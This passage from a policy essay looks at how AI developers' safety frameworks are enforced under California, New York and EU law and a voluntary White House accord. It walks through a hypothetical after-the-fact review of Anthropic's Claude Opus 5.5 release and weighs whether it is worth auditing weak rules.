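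Gallagher thinks this sum is too small to deter anyone. When she wrote, Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes, and it has grown since. But the fine is not the only deterrent, because a finding that a company lied about safety could cost it far more in lost customers and lawsuits. Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the law has no mechanism for independently verifying that a developer followed its framework, so the attorney general can act on a violation only after learning of it some other way.

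New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow a framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so no developer could have broken its main rules as of December 2026. WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further, adding audits from 2028. California also provides for a registry of auditors, which could help a company find a qualified auditor but doesn't by itself oblige the company to hire one.

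The European Union has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million for one violation.

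Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply, take on duties similar to those in California. Kahn notes that the code also calls on developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access for testing. This provides some of the access that compliance reviewers need, but testing a model is different from reviewing internal records, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved it.

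None of the best-known official actions so far is a ruling that a developer broke its own framework. OpenAI disputes the Midas Project's complaint that it violated California's law over GPT-5.3-Codex. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation.

The most forceful step came under export-control law. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension under an export-control directive, citing national security. The case shows that a government can stop a released model quickly. It provides little evidence about whether developers follow their safety frameworks, because the directive did not depend on whether Anthropic had followed its own.

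Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. Wang and colleagues had found that the 2023 commitments did not specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and recommended that signatories report on each promise within six months. If the companies did that for the new accord, the first reports would be due by the end of March 2027.

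### An illustration: reviewing the release of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. The following example shows how an after-the-fact review of that release could work, and does not imply that Anthropic skipped a check or broke a rule.

| Question | What public documents can answer | Which internal record would settle the rest |
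|---|---|---|
| Was the check done? | Which tests the company reports | The test plan, and logs showing every attempt and the version tested |
| Was it done before the decision? | The dates of the release and the safety report | Dated test results and the message approving the release |
| Did the answer reflect the evidence? | The reported scores and the company's reasoning | Raw results and earlier drafts of the safety report |
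| Did an unfavourable answer change the decision? | That the release went ahead, plus any delay or restriction the company announced | Decision minutes, the launch schedule and any waivers |
| Did the rule stay fixed? | Dated versions of the published policy | Dated drafts and the internal limits for each test |

The last question is the easiest to answer from the public record, since a reviewer can compare the policy in force on 22 September with earlier versions. But a published policy often lets staff set the exact pass mark. If staff had changed a pass mark in early September, the policy would look the same, and only a dated internal document would show the change.

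For the fourth question, the release itself is almost useless as evidence. Every result might have been favourable, or one might have been unfavourable and Anthropic might have added a safeguard, granted a waiver or decided that the result did not matter. Meeting minutes should show which of these happened. The launch schedule also helps, because a date that moved after a bad result suggests that the result had some effect.

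Drafts matter for the third question because a final report may be accurate and still leave out something that worried the testers. If an early draft called a result "concerning" and the published version called it "within expectations", the reviewer should check whether new evidence justified the change. It may well have, for example if staff found a fault in the test and reran it.

Anthropic might reasonably refuse to publish many of these records, but a reviewer could see them in confidence. Homewood and colleagues rate internal documents by sensitivity and place board minutes and approval emails in the middle of their scale, below system logs and test results. A reviewer could therefore learn much about timing and decisions from the less sensitive files and ask for raw logs only where dates or accounts conflict.

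METR's embedded team could not have watched this decision, because Anthropic announced the start of the team's access 23 days after the release. The team could still examine the files, if its agreement covers past releases and Anthropic has kept them. Minutes and drafts written at the time would be better evidence than interviews, since people who know how a release turned out may remember being more confident, or more worried, than they were.

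The reviewer would also have to decide which rules to apply. Besides its voluntary safety policy, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to satisfy California's law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Since February 2026, the voluntary policy has not committed Anthropic to pausing unilaterally either. A reviewer might find a very worrying result, see that Anthropic released the model anyway, and correctly conclude that it had complied with both documents.

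### Is it worth auditing a weak rule?

Gallagher uses Anthropic's compliance framework to argue that auditing alone can't fix the problem. She thinks Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass, so an auditor would probably find that the company had complied. The public might then take the auditor's approval as evidence of safety.

Her argument is sound when nearly any conduct would satisfy the rule. If a company promises only that it "may" consult outside experts, it complies whether or not it consults them. The public then learns almost nothing from a pass, as with a checklist that nearly every unsound project passes. Making the auditor more independent would hardly help, because the weakness is in the rule.

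Defenders of auditing can reply that a modest rule is still worth checking if it is precise, because someone can tighten it later. For example, a company might promise to finish each test before approving a release and to record the dates. An auditor could examine those records even if the test itself was bad, and a later version of the rule could require more attempts or a stricter pass mark. Homewood and colleagues add that reviewers can list the commitments that were too vague to assess. Even an inconclusive review would then show the company which commitments to rewrite.

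The Inter-American Development Bank's experience gives this reply some support. Its evaluators could document recurring faults partly because every project team had answered the same questions, and the bank later added questions about some of those faults. But that took about ten years, and in the meantime project teams learned how to score well. AI developers may not have ten years, and their rules have tended to become weaker.

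It therefore matters who can change the rule. Gallagher points out that in US financial auditing, a specialist non-profit overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, not the companies being audited. She also cites Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for the government to set the outcomes it wants for AI and license private bodies to develop the technical methods.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and AVERI adviser, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards yet, and that California's reluctance to prescribe them may be a strength. His argument is strongest for the content of tests, since last year's test of hacking ability may be useless for this year's models. It is much weaker for procedural rules, such as requiring a test to finish before approval or a waiver to include a name and a reason, because these don't become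 outdated when models improve.

Amodei now wants to go further than either audits or disclosure. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he favours mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a dangerous model. He compares this to aircraft inspection. The developer would no longer make the final decision, but the agency would still need a standard for unacceptable risk and access to the same dated results as any auditor.
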